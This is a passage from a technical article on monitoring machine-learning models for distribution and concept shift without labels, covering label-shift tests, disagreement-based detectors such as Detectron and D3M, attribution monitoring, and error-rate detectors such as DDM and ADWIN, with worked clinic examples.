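| Wider definition | 180 | 90 | 270 | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Epidemic | 360 | 120 | 480 | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| More referrals | 160 | 320 | 480 | 7 | 513 | 520 |

Without labels, the clinic knows only how many patients have high readings and how many have low ones. The wider definition moves 90 patients with high readings from "well" to "ill", which leaves both totals unchanged. The epidemic also changes what a high reading implies, but it does this by bringing in more ill patients, most of whom have high readings, so the totals change. A concept shift doesn't show in the inputs if, for every input, the changes in the number of cases with each label add up to zero.

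In *Change with Delayed Labeling*, Žliobaitė (2010) analysed which changes an operator can detect before the labels arrive. The answer depends on how a change affects both P(X) and P(Y|X). In their tutorial *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, Krempl and Spiliopoulou explain that a change in P(Y|X) can be detected from unlabelled data only if it is related to a change in P(X). They also warn of false alarms. In the last row of the table, for example, the extra referrals produce the same totals as the epidemic, but the model's probabilities are still correct.

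The strength of an alarm as evidence that the definition has changed therefore depends on how often the two kinds of change occur together. Suppose the definition changes in 2% of months, and the inputs also change in 60% of those months. In the remaining months, the inputs change harmlessly 10% of the time. The clinic's detector catches 80% of all input changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of months without one. An alarm then occurs in 50% of the months when the definition changes and 12.5% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, an alarm raises the probability that the definition has changed from 2% to 7.5%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1.2%.

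An alarm is thus a reason to check some diagnoses, but most alarms will have another explanation. Collecting more readings would help only up to a point. Even a detector that caught every change in the inputs would raise an alarm after only 62% of changes of definition, which is the 60% that affect the inputs plus 5% of the other 40% by chance. The clinic can't estimate the 60% from unlabelled data. It would need past changes of definition that somebody discovered by other means.

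Past experience may also mislead if someone benefits from keeping the inputs the same. Solozobov raises the possibility of attacks that preserve the distribution of inputs while changing which of them are harmful. For example, if card thieves copied the spending habits of honest customers, those habits would no longer be reliable evidence of honesty, but a comparison of old and new transactions would show little difference.

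### What an assumed link can guarantee

An operator who can't rely on P(X) and P(Y|X) changing together by coincidence might instead assume a specific link between them. The best-known such assumption is label shift. Under label shift, any change in the share of ill patients at the clinic also changes the share of high readings, so enough data would reveal it.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) uses the assumption to detect a change as unlabelled cases arrive one at a time. If the clinic knows the size of epidemic to look for, it can do this with a running total. Each high reading adds ln(0.48/0.27), or about 0.58, and each low reading subtracts ln(0.73/0.52), or about 0.34. Whenever the total falls below zero, the clinic resets it to zero. Before the epidemic, each patient lowers the total by 0.09 on average, apart from these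 resets, so it tends to stay near zero. Once the epidemic starts, each patient raises it by 0.10 on average. If the clinic sets the alarm at 4, an epidemic will typically trigger it after about 40 patients.

The change of definition triggers the detector no more often than chance does, because it breaks the label-shift assumption that P(high|ill) and P(high|well) stay fixed. Both change, but P(high) stays at 0.27, so each patient still lowers the total by 0.09 on average. Assuming label shift therefore guarantees that one kind of concept shift will be detected, but only by ruling out the others. The readings can sometimes refute that assumption but can't confirm it.

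Another possible link is that each class forms its own cluster of inputs, with the boundary between the classes running through the gap. UCDD, one of the ten detectors in the review by Lukats and colleagues, depends on something like this. It divides the inputs into two clusters, treats the clusters as classes, and checks for changes near the boundary between them. This could help if a sensor is replaced and all its readings move up by two units, since the clusters and the correct boundary then move together. It wouldn't help with the news reader who buys a house and loses interest in articles about dwelling houses, because the two clusters of articles stay where they were when the reader's interest switches from one to the other.

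Both links are worth using when the operator has independent reason to believe they hold. An epidemiologist may know that a new strain of a disease produces the same test results as the old one, which supports assuming label shift. Without such knowledge, the lack of an alarm shows at most that no change of the assumed kind has happened.

### Experiments that change only the labels

Two studies from 2026 altered the labels while keeping the inputs fixed, and both compared the result with a change in the inputs.

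Sanderink trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and a second model to estimate how badly the classifier would do on each image. The warning score for each batch of 10,000 images was the average of these estimates. The first test used 95 batches of corrupted photographs, made with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. A batch counted as broken if the classifier's loss on it was more than twice its loss on clean images, and 78 batches met this criterion. The score separated broken batches from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.955, meaning that a random broken batch had a higher score than a random intact one about 95.5% of the time.

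For the second test, Sanderink took the same 10,000 clean photographs and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.458 to 16.26, but the warning score was identical every time and its AUROC was exactly 0.500. Seven other methods, including average confidence and entropy, also had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. All seven had scored at least 0.998 when the task was to identify corrupted batches with low accuracy.

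Sanderink describes the 0.500 as "mechanically guaranteed", since the score never receives the labels. It is best read as a check that no labels leaked into the calculation. Comparing the two tests is still useful because they used the same classifier and score, so the quality of the score can't explain the failure. The second model, trained to predict errors, added little even in the successful test. On the same corrupted batches, a simpler measure of how unusual the images' features were had an AUROC of 0.961, slightly better than the second model's 0.955.

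Solozobov ran a similar comparison on 1.37 million loans issued through Lending Club, an American lending platform, between 2008 and 2018. A lender may wait one to three years to find out whether a borrower defaults, so monitoring without labels would be especially useful here. The model was a logistic regression trained on loans from 2008. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008, using the borrowers' data, the model's predicted risks, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence.

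The first two monitors used the population stability index, a common measure in finance. It divides values into bins and adds up, over all bins,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index for the clinic's extra referrals is 0.21 × 0.575 + 0.21 × 0.339 = 0.19, just below the usual rule-of-thumb alarm threshold of 0.2 and below the 0.25 that Solozobov used. A clinic using either threshold would probably take no action, although 31 patients are enough for a statistical test to detect the change most of the time. The index is zero for the wider definition.

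Solozobov added noise to three of the borrowers' financial measurements in one version of the data. A second version had the same noise and also switched some of the labels, from 2% in 2009 to 20% in the later years. A third had no noise but switched more labels, rising from 3% to 25%. The results for 2013 were typical:

| Version of the 2013 data | Index for borrowers' data | Index for predicted risks | Entropy monitor | Confidence monitor |
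|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.890 | 1.029 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise | 1.944 | 1.211 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise and switched labels | 1.944 | 1.211 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Switched labels only | 1.890 | 1.029 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Switching labels made no difference to any monitor in any of the ten years, with or without noise. The design guarantees this result, as it did with the shuffled photographs. Solozobov reports the same pattern for 590,540 online transactions used to study fraud.

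The version with noise alone is not a clean example of covariate shift, as Solozobov acknowledges, because P(Y|X) also changed. The labels stayed the same while the measurements became less accurate, so a given recorded income became weaker evidence about the borrower. The monitors responded, though not always in the expected direction, because the noise also altered the distribution of the inputs. In 2013 the noise lowered the entropy and confidence figures, moving both away from an alarm.

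### How well detectors find changes in the inputs

Even when a change affects the inputs, existing detectors may miss it or flag it among many false alarms. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on detection without labels and selected ten detectors that were described fully enough to implement. They ran seven on 11 streams of real data, leaving out two whose implementations were too slow and one whose results depended mostly on chance.

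The researchers could score the alarms directly on only one stream, which consists of 52,848 recordings of insects in a trap, each described by 33 features. Temperature affects how fast the insects beat their wings, and the stream's creators ordered the recordings so that the temperature changed abruptly five times. These changes affect the inputs, so the impossibility argument doesn't apply. The table shows the four detectors with the best combined scores. The combined score is the average gap between false alarms divided by the average delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected.

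| Detector | Changes missed | Average delay, in recordings | Average gap between false alarms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 60% | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM, which tests each feature separately | 0% | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL, which fits bell curves to the old data | 20% | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM, which tests within clusters | 0% | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |

(D3's figures are averages over repeated runs, so its combined score doesn't follow exactly from the other columns.)

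D3 had by far the best combined score because it raised so few false alarms, but it missed three of the five changes. An operator who most needs to avoid missing a change would do better with BNDM, which found all five but raised a false alarm about every 5,000 recordings. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because Lukats and colleagues tried many settings for each detector and reported the best, whereas an operator has to choose the settings before knowing when the changes will occur.

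For the other ten streams, the researchers had to judge the detectors indirectly. They retrained a classifier after every alarm and measured its accuracy, but this favours detectors that raise alarms often, whether or not anything has changed. A second measure, the gain in accuracy per alarm, favours detectors that raise few. The two measures were negatively correlated on seven of the 11 streams, so these results are weak evidence of which detector finds real changes.

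The benchmark also couldn't test whether detectors notice pure concept shift. Lukats and colleagues point out that many artificial streams introduce drift by changing only the rule that assigns the labels. They considered these unsuitable for testing input-only detectors and built two new streams in which the features change as well. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means that a good score is evidence of sensitivity to changed inputs. A method called a "concept drift detector" may therefore score well without being able to detect changes of meaning.

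Solozobov's loan data showed the opposite problem, an alarm that never stops. Without any artificial changes, two of the four monitors had crossed their thresholds by 2009. All four had done so by 2012, and they stayed above them until 2018. The mix of borrowers and lending standards had changed a great deal since 2008, so the alarms correctly indicated a change in the inputs, but the lender could not tell from them whether the change was harmful. Regular retraining with a newer reference year might have reduced the problem, and Solozobov describes the fixed reference as a stress test.

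Large samples make such alarms more likely. If P(high) at a clinic rose from 0.27 to 0.275, the difference would be highly significant in a test on 100,000 patients, though it would hardly matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none of the changes was important in practice.

Solozobov argues that the size of the raw figures can still separate artificial damage from natural drift, because noise raised the index for borrowers' data by up to 1.84. Measuring that increase requires a clean copy of the same year's data, which a lender wouldn't have. Without that copy, the two can be hard to tell apart, since the index was 1.944 with noise in 2013 and 1.958 without noise in 2018.

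## Detecting failures from disagreement between models

Input-only detectors raise alarms about harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A more selective method looks for alternative models that fit the training data about as well as the deployed model, and measures how much they can disagree with it on new inputs. If all the alternatives agree with the deployed model, the change in the inputs is probably harmless, provided the labels still mean the same thing. If some disagree, the training data are ambiguous about how to label the new inputs.

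In the version of the clinic example where the test gives a number, any cut-off between 5.2 and 5.8 fits the 20 training patients. Suppose the official cut-off for illness is 5.4 and the deployed model uses 5.5. A patient's label is in dispute if another cut-off between 5.2 and 5.8 would change it.

| New patients | Labels in dispute | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, as in training | 6% | 1% |
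| Readings spread evenly from 5 to 6 | 60% | 10% |
| All readings at 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Readings from 0 to 10, official cut-off lowered to 3 | 6% | 25% |

In the second row, disagreement rises with the error. In the third, a novelty detector would flag readings that the model labels correctly, while the alternative cut-offs all agree. The last row has the largest error, but disagreement stays at its normal level because every alternative cut-off comes from the old labels.

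*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), an early method of this type, trains a "student" model to imitate the deployed one and monitors the student's imitation errors, which depend only on the inputs.

### Detectron: training models to disagree

A single imitation may happen to agree with the deployed model even where other good models would not. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore train the alternatives to disagree as much as they can. Their method, Detectron, works as follows:

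1. Collect a small batch of n new inputs without labels. Ten may be enough.
2. Train another classifier of the same type as the deployed one. Its training rewards correct labels on the old data and, with a much lower weight, labels on the new inputs that differ from the deployed classifier's. Each new input has a weight of 1/(n+1), so the whole batch counts for less than one training case.
3. Set aside the new inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after five classifiers, or sooner if no inputs are left.
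4. Calculate the disagreement rate, the share of the batch that at least one of these classifiers labelled differently from the deployed one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 batches of unseen inputs from the training distribution. Their disagreement rates form the reference distribution.
6. Raise an alarm if the rate for the new batch exceeds 95% of the reference rates.

The clinic's cut-offs show why the third step helps. A cut-off of 5.2 disagrees with the model on readings between 5.2 and 5.5, but only a cut-off above 5.5 can disagree with it on readings between 5.5 and 5.8.

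The reference distribution is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree about almost anything. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the alternative classifiers for too long, disagreement approached 100% on both old and new inputs. They therefore stopped training if accuracy on held-out data fell by more than 5%. Disagreement indicates a harmful shift when it is easier to learn on the new inputs than on the old ones.

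A variant of the test averages the probabilities predicted by the deployed classifier and the alternatives, calculates the entropy of that average for each input, and compares the distribution of these entropies between the old and new batches. This uses more information than a count of changed labels.

Ginsberg and colleagues apply Detectron only to covariate shift because, they write, without labels "covariate shift is the only type of distribution shift that can be identified". This is slightly too strong, since label shift usually changes the inputs too, but they are right to exclude pure concept shift.

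### D3M: sampling instead of training

Detectron has to keep the training data and train new classifiers for every batch it checks. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping the data, and the extra training may be too slow or expensive. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both problems with a method called D3M, which has three stages:

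1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the possible scores for each label, instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction under this distribution serves as the deployed model.
2. Calibrate the alarm on held-out inputs from the training distribution. For each batch, sample 5,000 alternative sets of labels from the network, calculate how often each set differs from the deployed model's labels, and keep the highest rate. A thousand batches give a reference distribution of 1,000 such maximums.
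3. For a new batch of the same size, calculate the maximum disagreement rate in the same way. Raise an alarm if it lies in the top 10% of the reference distribution, or in a smaller top share for fewer false alarms.

After calibration, D3M needs neither the training data nor further training. But the sampled labels are only a rough substitute for alternative models. D3M samples scores for each input separately, then draws a label at random from the resulting probabilities, so a set of labels need not come from any single rule that fits the data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling is not limited to the well-fitting rules in their theory.

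The random draw also mixes ambiguity with label noise. In the original clinic, where readings are either high or low, a well-trained model labels everybody "well" but predicts a one-in-three chance of illness for a high reading. Labels drawn from its probabilities would differ from its own labels for 10% of patients on average. After the doctors refer more patients with high readings, this would rise to 16.7%, even if the training data had established both probabilities precisely. An alarm would be reasonable, because the share of wrong labels also rises from 10% to 16.7%, but retraining wouldn't help, because the probabilities are still right. If the definition of illness widens instead, the average disagreement stays at 10% while the share of wrong labels rises to 19%.

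### Detection rates on three datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs chosen to resemble those in CIFAR-10. In UCI Heart Disease, the training patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new ones from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, and the new images came from a hospital that contributed no training data. The table shows how often each method detected the change from 50 unlabelled inputs.

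| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | UCI Heart Disease | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy of predictions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as D3 does. On CIFAR-10.1, this test and MMD had detection rates no higher than their 5% false-alarm rate. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that a general comparison needs more than 50 of them. Detectron and D3M have an easier task because they look only for differences that matter to the classification. On the heart data, however, the classifier test did better than either, so looking only for changes that could affect the labels doesn't always make detection easier.

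This table leaves out Detectron's entropy variant, which had detection rates of 0.92 on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.00 on the other two datasets in the tests by Ginsberg and colleagues. The comparison also favours D3M because it could raise false alarms up to 10% of the time, while the figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful changes, which an operator can't do for a change that hasn't happened yet. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and averaged only those.

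D3M's detection rate varied widely on small samples. On the heart data, it averaged 0.38 with 10 patients but 0.25 with 20, and its standard deviation across the ten runs with 50 patients was 0.33. With 200 inputs, the average rose to 0.99 on both the heart data and CIFAR-10.1. D3M is therefore better suited to checking large batches than to raising an early alarm.

A test on hospital records checked for the opposite problem, alarms about harmless changes. The records covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data up to mid-2017 lost little or no accuracy in the half-yearly batches from 2018 to 2021. Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M raised few alarms over this period compared with the other methods.

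They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M and every other method raised an alarm, so D3M's advantage on the hospital data was its low rate of false alarms. The researchers knew the change over time was harmless because they had the outcomes. D3M would also have raised no alarm if the inputs had stayed the same but their relation to mortality had changed.

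### A flaw in training for disagreement

Detectron's training objective can fail when there are more than two classes. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove this both for Detectron and for a related method that uses disagreement to estimate an upper limit on a model's error. The quantity that these methods want to maximise is

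disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs

Both rates come from counting changed labels. A count doesn't change smoothly as a network adjusts its probabilities, so the methods train on a smooth substitute. The substitute is inconsistent if an alternative model can optimise it perfectly without maximising the original quantity.

Suppose there are five classes, A to E, the deployed classifier labels a certain kind of input A, and agreement on old inputs of this kind carries half as much weight as disagreement on new ones. The alternative model should then choose another label, because disagreeing on the new inputs outweighs agreeing on the old ones. But Detectron's substitute objective rewards it for spreading probability evenly over B, C, D and E. The best probabilities are 1/3 for A and 1/6 for each of the others, so A remains the most likely label and the models agree. With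 only two classes, the other class would get the whole remaining 2/3, and the models would disagree.

The repair changes the loss on new inputs to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the alternative model gives to A. This rewards a low p, however the rest is divided among the other four classes. Marchant and colleagues state that the repaired objective is consistent for any number of classes, but the example casts doubt on this. The best value of p is still 1/3, and the loss is the same whether the remaining 2/3 goes to one class or is split evenly among four. With an even split, each of the four gets only 1/6, so the alternative model still predicts A. The new loss therefore permits disagreement in cases where the old one prevented it, but doesn't guarantee it.

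It does help in practice. On the heart data with all five grades of severity as labels, the repaired version of Detectron had a higher AUROC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones:

| New patients in the batch | Original loss | Repaired loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

Marchant and colleagues tried the repair in the method that puts an upper limit on a model's error, and it found the larger gap in disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. If the search finds too little disagreement, the limit on the error comes out too low.

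The flaw doesn't affect the earlier Detectron results for heart disease and Camelyon17, which used two classes. It also doesn't affect D3M, which doesn't train models to disagree. The repair doesn't extend these methods to concept shift, because Marchant and colleagues assume throughout that the correct label for each input stays the same.

### What D3M's guarantee assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an ideal version of D3M detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions. Let f be the deployed model, g the rule for correct labels in training and g′ the rule in use. The model's performance has deteriorated if

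Puse(f ≠ g′) > Ptrain(f ≠ g)

The ideal version of D3M looks instead for a rule h that fits the training data well and for which

Puse(f ≠ h) > Ptrain(f ≠ h)

The new rule g′ appears only in the first condition. To connect the two conditions, the researchers assume that g and g′ are the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of definition. If the input distribution stays the same, the two sides of the second condition are equal for every h, however many errors the new definition causes.

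When the correct rule g has not changed, a real deterioration implies that some good rule disagrees more with the model, because g itself does, as long as the method considers it. But disagreement can also rise without a deterioration. If the clinic's model used the official cut-off of 5.4, readings between 5 and 6 would still put 60% of labels in dispute, but the model would make no errors. An alarm means that the old data can't rule out a deterioration, which is weaker evidence than an actual error.

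A lemma in the paper addresses the missing direction, that more disagreement implies more error, but its condition can't hold for any actual increase in disagreement. The condition is that the increase is at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the model's training error. Whether f and h disagree depends only on the inputs, so the probability of disagreement can rise by at most κ.

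The guarantee also depends on which rules the method considers. If all readings move to 15, for example, disagreement increases only if the method considers rules other than cut-offs, such as "ill between 5.5 and 12". Nguyen and colleagues describe this trade-off with the formula

largest increase in disagreement = δ − 2η

Here δ is the total variation distance, and η measures how far the available rules fall short of the best conceivable rule at agreeing on old inputs while disagreeing on new ones. If the rules are very flexible, η can approach zero, and the method then responds to almost any change in the inputs. The method may miss harmful changes if the rules are very restricted.

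Detection can also fail when the deployed model is poor. Two good rules can disagree on up to 2e of the training cases, where e is the highest error they are allowed, so a high e can make the reference rates high too. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the maximum disagreement on new inputs is no higher than on old ones, the detection rate is only of the same order as the false-alarm rate.

The alternative models must also be able to learn the rules that would disagree. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, 2026) tried the approach on artificial data streams, using ensembles of 100 models. For each batch, they trained the models on the reverse of their own predicted labels, then tested whether the pattern of disagreement differed between the first and second halves of the batch. Neural networks worked fairly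 well. Incremental decision trees, which learn mainly by growing new branches, often responded late or raised false alarms. On one stream with abrupt changes, the networks took an average of 685 cases to detect a change and raised one false alarm, while the trees took 1,400 cases and raised 17.

The researchers blame the trees' rigidity, since an incremental tree rarely revises its splits. Ginsberg and colleagues used decision trees successfully on the heart data, but theirs learned from the whole training set at once. The problem therefore seems to come from incremental learning rather than from trees in general.

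### Disputed inputs and changed definitions

Disagreement can help an operator decide which labels to collect. When Ginsberg and colleagues removed the images on which their classifiers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining images rose, so the deployed classifier was wrong more often on the disputed images. Under covariate shift, it makes sense to label such cases first.

This policy can be misleading after a change of definition. Suppose the clinic diagnoses only the patients on whom the good models disagree, those with readings between 5.2 and 5.8. When the official cut-off falls to 3, all of these patients count as ill. The clinic lowers its model's cut-off to 5.2, and the model now matches all of their diagnoses. But it is still wrong about the 22% of patients with readings between 3 and 5.2. To find the error, the clinic also needs to diagnose some patients on whom all the good models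 agree.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a study of monitoring for risk decisions, suggests that disagreement can detect some concept drift if models with different architectures respond differently to the same change in P(Y|X). But fixed models can't respond to such a change. The paper also notes that disagreement remains low if a "challenger" model was trained on the same biased data as the deployed one.

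A challenger trained on recent labels can reveal a change of meaning. After the original clinic widens its definition of illness, a challenger trained on the new diagnoses would label high readings ill while the deployed model would still label them well, so the two would disagree about 27% of patients. But the challenger can't be trained until those diagnoses are available, and the paper estimates that retraining can add a delay of weeks to months.

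A disagreement-based detector can also depend on labels in a less visible way. The method used by Sá Neves and colleagues trains harder on each batch when the ensemble's current error is high. If that error is computed from true labels, it carries information about any new boundary between classes. Some of their artificial streams change this boundary, so a successful alarm on those streams may not be evidence that disagreement detects a change of meaning without labels.

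*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) provides a more direct test, using an input-only detector of harmful shifts for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. When the researchers changed P(Y|X) and left the inputs alone, accuracy collapsed but the detection score stayed at its no-shift level. When they changed the label frequencies, accuracy barely fell, but the detector responded wherever the change substantially affected the inputs. Its alarms tracked the size of the change in the inputs more closely than they tracked the loss of accuracy.

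### Monitoring feature attributions

Another type of detector monitors how the deployed model arrives at its predictions. A feature attribution measures how much one feature, such as blood pressure, raised or lowered a particular prediction. A common measure is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the feature to every possible combination of the others. The attributions for a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. In a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

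*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's attributions for old and new inputs. As in D3, a classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 indicates that the model uses its features differently on the new inputs.

One advantage of monitoring attributions is that a change in a feature the model ignores causes no alarm, because that feature's attribution is always zero. Attributions can also change when the distribution of predictions does not. For example, suppose a model adds two independent measurements, the first spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the sums have the same distribution, but the contribution of each measurement changes.

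In an experiment with 50,000 old and 50,000 new cases, two measurements became slightly correlated, but their individual distributions stayed the same. Tests on each measurement separately found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the attributions found very strong evidence of a difference. A test on both measurements together could also detect the correlation.

Because the model is fixed, its attributions depend only on the inputs, so the impossibility argument covers them too. Mougan and colleagues say that their method doesn't overcome the known impossibility results. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis, gives a counterexample in which two features swap their importance. To put numbers on it, suppose a patient's risk score used to be

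3 × blood pressure + 1 × weight

where both measurements are independent and on the same scale, with an average of 0. Later the correct weights become 1 and 3. The inputs have the same distribution as before, and so do the correct scores. For a patient of average weight whose blood pressure is one unit above average, the correct score falls from 3 to 1. The deployed model still predicts 3 and still attributes all of it to blood pressure. Since this is true of every patient, the distribution of attributions doesn't change at all.

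With new labels, attributions can help show what has changed. A second model trained on the new scores would give blood pressure a coefficient of 1 and weight a coefficient of 3, so the two models' attributions would differ even for the same patients. Mougan Navarro confirmed this in a simulation with nonlinear models, where the distributions of inputs, labels and predictions all appeared unchanged but the attributions differed. In real use, attributions may differ somewhat between models trained on different samples even if nothing has changed, so an operator would need to know how much they normally vary between models trained on old labels.

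## Monitoring the error rate

Once an operator has the correct labels for recent cases, the simplest check is to count how many the model got wrong. This can detect changes that no input-only detector can. For example, when the clinic's definition of illness widens, the error rate of a rule that classifies every patient as well rises from 10% to 19%. But the error rate depends on both the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels, so it can rise when the relation is unchanged and stay level when the relation no longer holds.

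### DDM

The drift detection method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), assumes that a model's error rate will stay level or fall as long as the data don't change. It works as follows:

1. After the i-th label arrives, calculate p, the share of predictions so far that were wrong, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Remember the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them pmin and smin.
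3. If p + s reaches pmin + 2smin, issue a warning and start storing the new cases.
4. If p + s reaches pmin + 3smin, raise an alarm. Train a new model on the cases stored since the warning and start counting again.
5. If the error falls back before it reaches the alarm level, treat the warning as false.

Suppose the clinic's model calls everybody well and has been wrong about 100 of its first 1,000 patients. Then pmin is 0.10, smin is 0.0095, and the alarm level is 0.128. Local doctors then start sending more patients with high readings, and the error rate among new patients rises to 16.7%. If errors arrive at exactly this rate, DDM issues a warning after about 170 new patients and an alarm after about 420. The clinic then trains a new model on the 250 patients who came between the warning and the alarm. These patients have the same chance of illness for each reading as earlier patients did,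 so the new model will almost certainly call everybody well too.

DDM detects changes more slowly as its history gets longer, because p is an average over all the cases since the last alarm. With 10,000 earlier patients instead of 1,000, the same alarm would take about 990 new patients.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets in which the labelling rule changes. In one of them every label reverses, and DDM cut the final error of a decision tree from 49.0% to 8.1%. For a perceptron, a simple linear classifier that keeps adjusting as it learns, the error fell only from 12.6% to 11.5%. They also tested DDM on electricity prices from New South Wales, where the task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. A tree trained on the recent cases that DDM selected was wrong on 10.4% of the last day's cases, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained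 on all the earlier data. They searched 134 other training windows, using the test labels, and found none better. But the researchers acknowledged that they did not know whether or when drift occurred in these data.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a detector that forgets old results when they no longer match recent ones. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results (1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction) and adjusts its length as follows:

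1. Add the latest result to the window, which now contains n results.
2. Consider every way of splitting the window into n0 older results and n1 newer ones.
3. For each split, compare the difference between the two error rates with the limit √(½ × (1/n0 + 1/n1) × ln(4n/δ)), where δ is the tolerated rate of false alarms.
4. If any difference exceeds its limit, raise an alarm and drop the oldest results until no difference does.

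The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to guess how fast the data will change. The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If the error rate has been constant throughout the window, the chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ.

This guarantee makes ADWIN slow to detect small changes. With 10,000 earlier patients and δ = 0.002, it would need about 2,300 new patients to detect the clinic's rise from 10% to 16.7%, more than twice as many as DDM. But if the error rate jumped to 50%, ADWIN would need only about 53 new patients, and DDM about 150. Common software versions of ADWIN use a tighter limit and react sooner. Unlike DDM, ADWIN also detects falls in the error rate.

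*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compares ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN ranked highest for the share of changes detected and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but took longer.

The results also depend on the classifier being monitored. On an artificial stream with gradual changes, Iovine and colleagues calculated the same combined score of delay, false alarms and missed changes that Lukats and colleagues used for input-only detectors. DDM had the best score of three detectors when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier (29.6) and the worst with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive (1.1). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) reports a similar spread on the electricity data after artificial label swaps. ADWIN's F1 score,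 which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, ranged from 0.19 to 0.68 across five classifiers.

### One error rate, several explanations

The clinic's extra referrals raised the error rate although a high reading meant the same as before. The meaning of a reading can also change without changing the error rate. Suppose a faulty batch of test kits gives random readings, 27% of them high. Now 10% of patients are ill whatever their reading, so the reading is no longer related to illness. But a rule that calls everybody well is still wrong about exactly 10% of patients, so there is no change in the error rate for DDM or ADWIN to detect.

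A clinic that records predicted probabilities could instead monitor squared error, the average of (predicted probability − label)², where the label is 1 for ill and 0 for well. The table compares the old model's values on both measures with the lowest that any model using the readings could achieve.

| Event | Error if everybody is called well | Lowest possible error | Squared error of old probabilities | Lowest possible squared error |
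|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 10% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| More referrals | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Faulty kits | 10% | 10% | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Wider definition | 19% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Epidemic | 40% | 16% | 0.212 | 0.127 |

Squared error does rise when the kits are faulty, because the old model still predicts a one-in-three chance of illness for a high reading. But it rises by about the same amount after the extra referrals, even though the model's probabilities are all still correct. Switching to squared error therefore lets the clinic detect the broken relation, but not distinguish it from the extra referrals.

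The clinic could tell these two events apart by calculating a separate error rate for each reading. After the extra referrals, the rule would still be wrong about 33% of patients with high readings and 1.4% of those with low ones. With faulty kits, both figures would be 10%. Tests that compare labels on similar inputs apply the same idea when inputs rarely repeat exactly.

### When a rise in error justifies a new model

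For a model that was as good as possible when the operator trained it, the rise in error has two parts:

rise in error = error that a new model could avoid + rise in the lowest possible error

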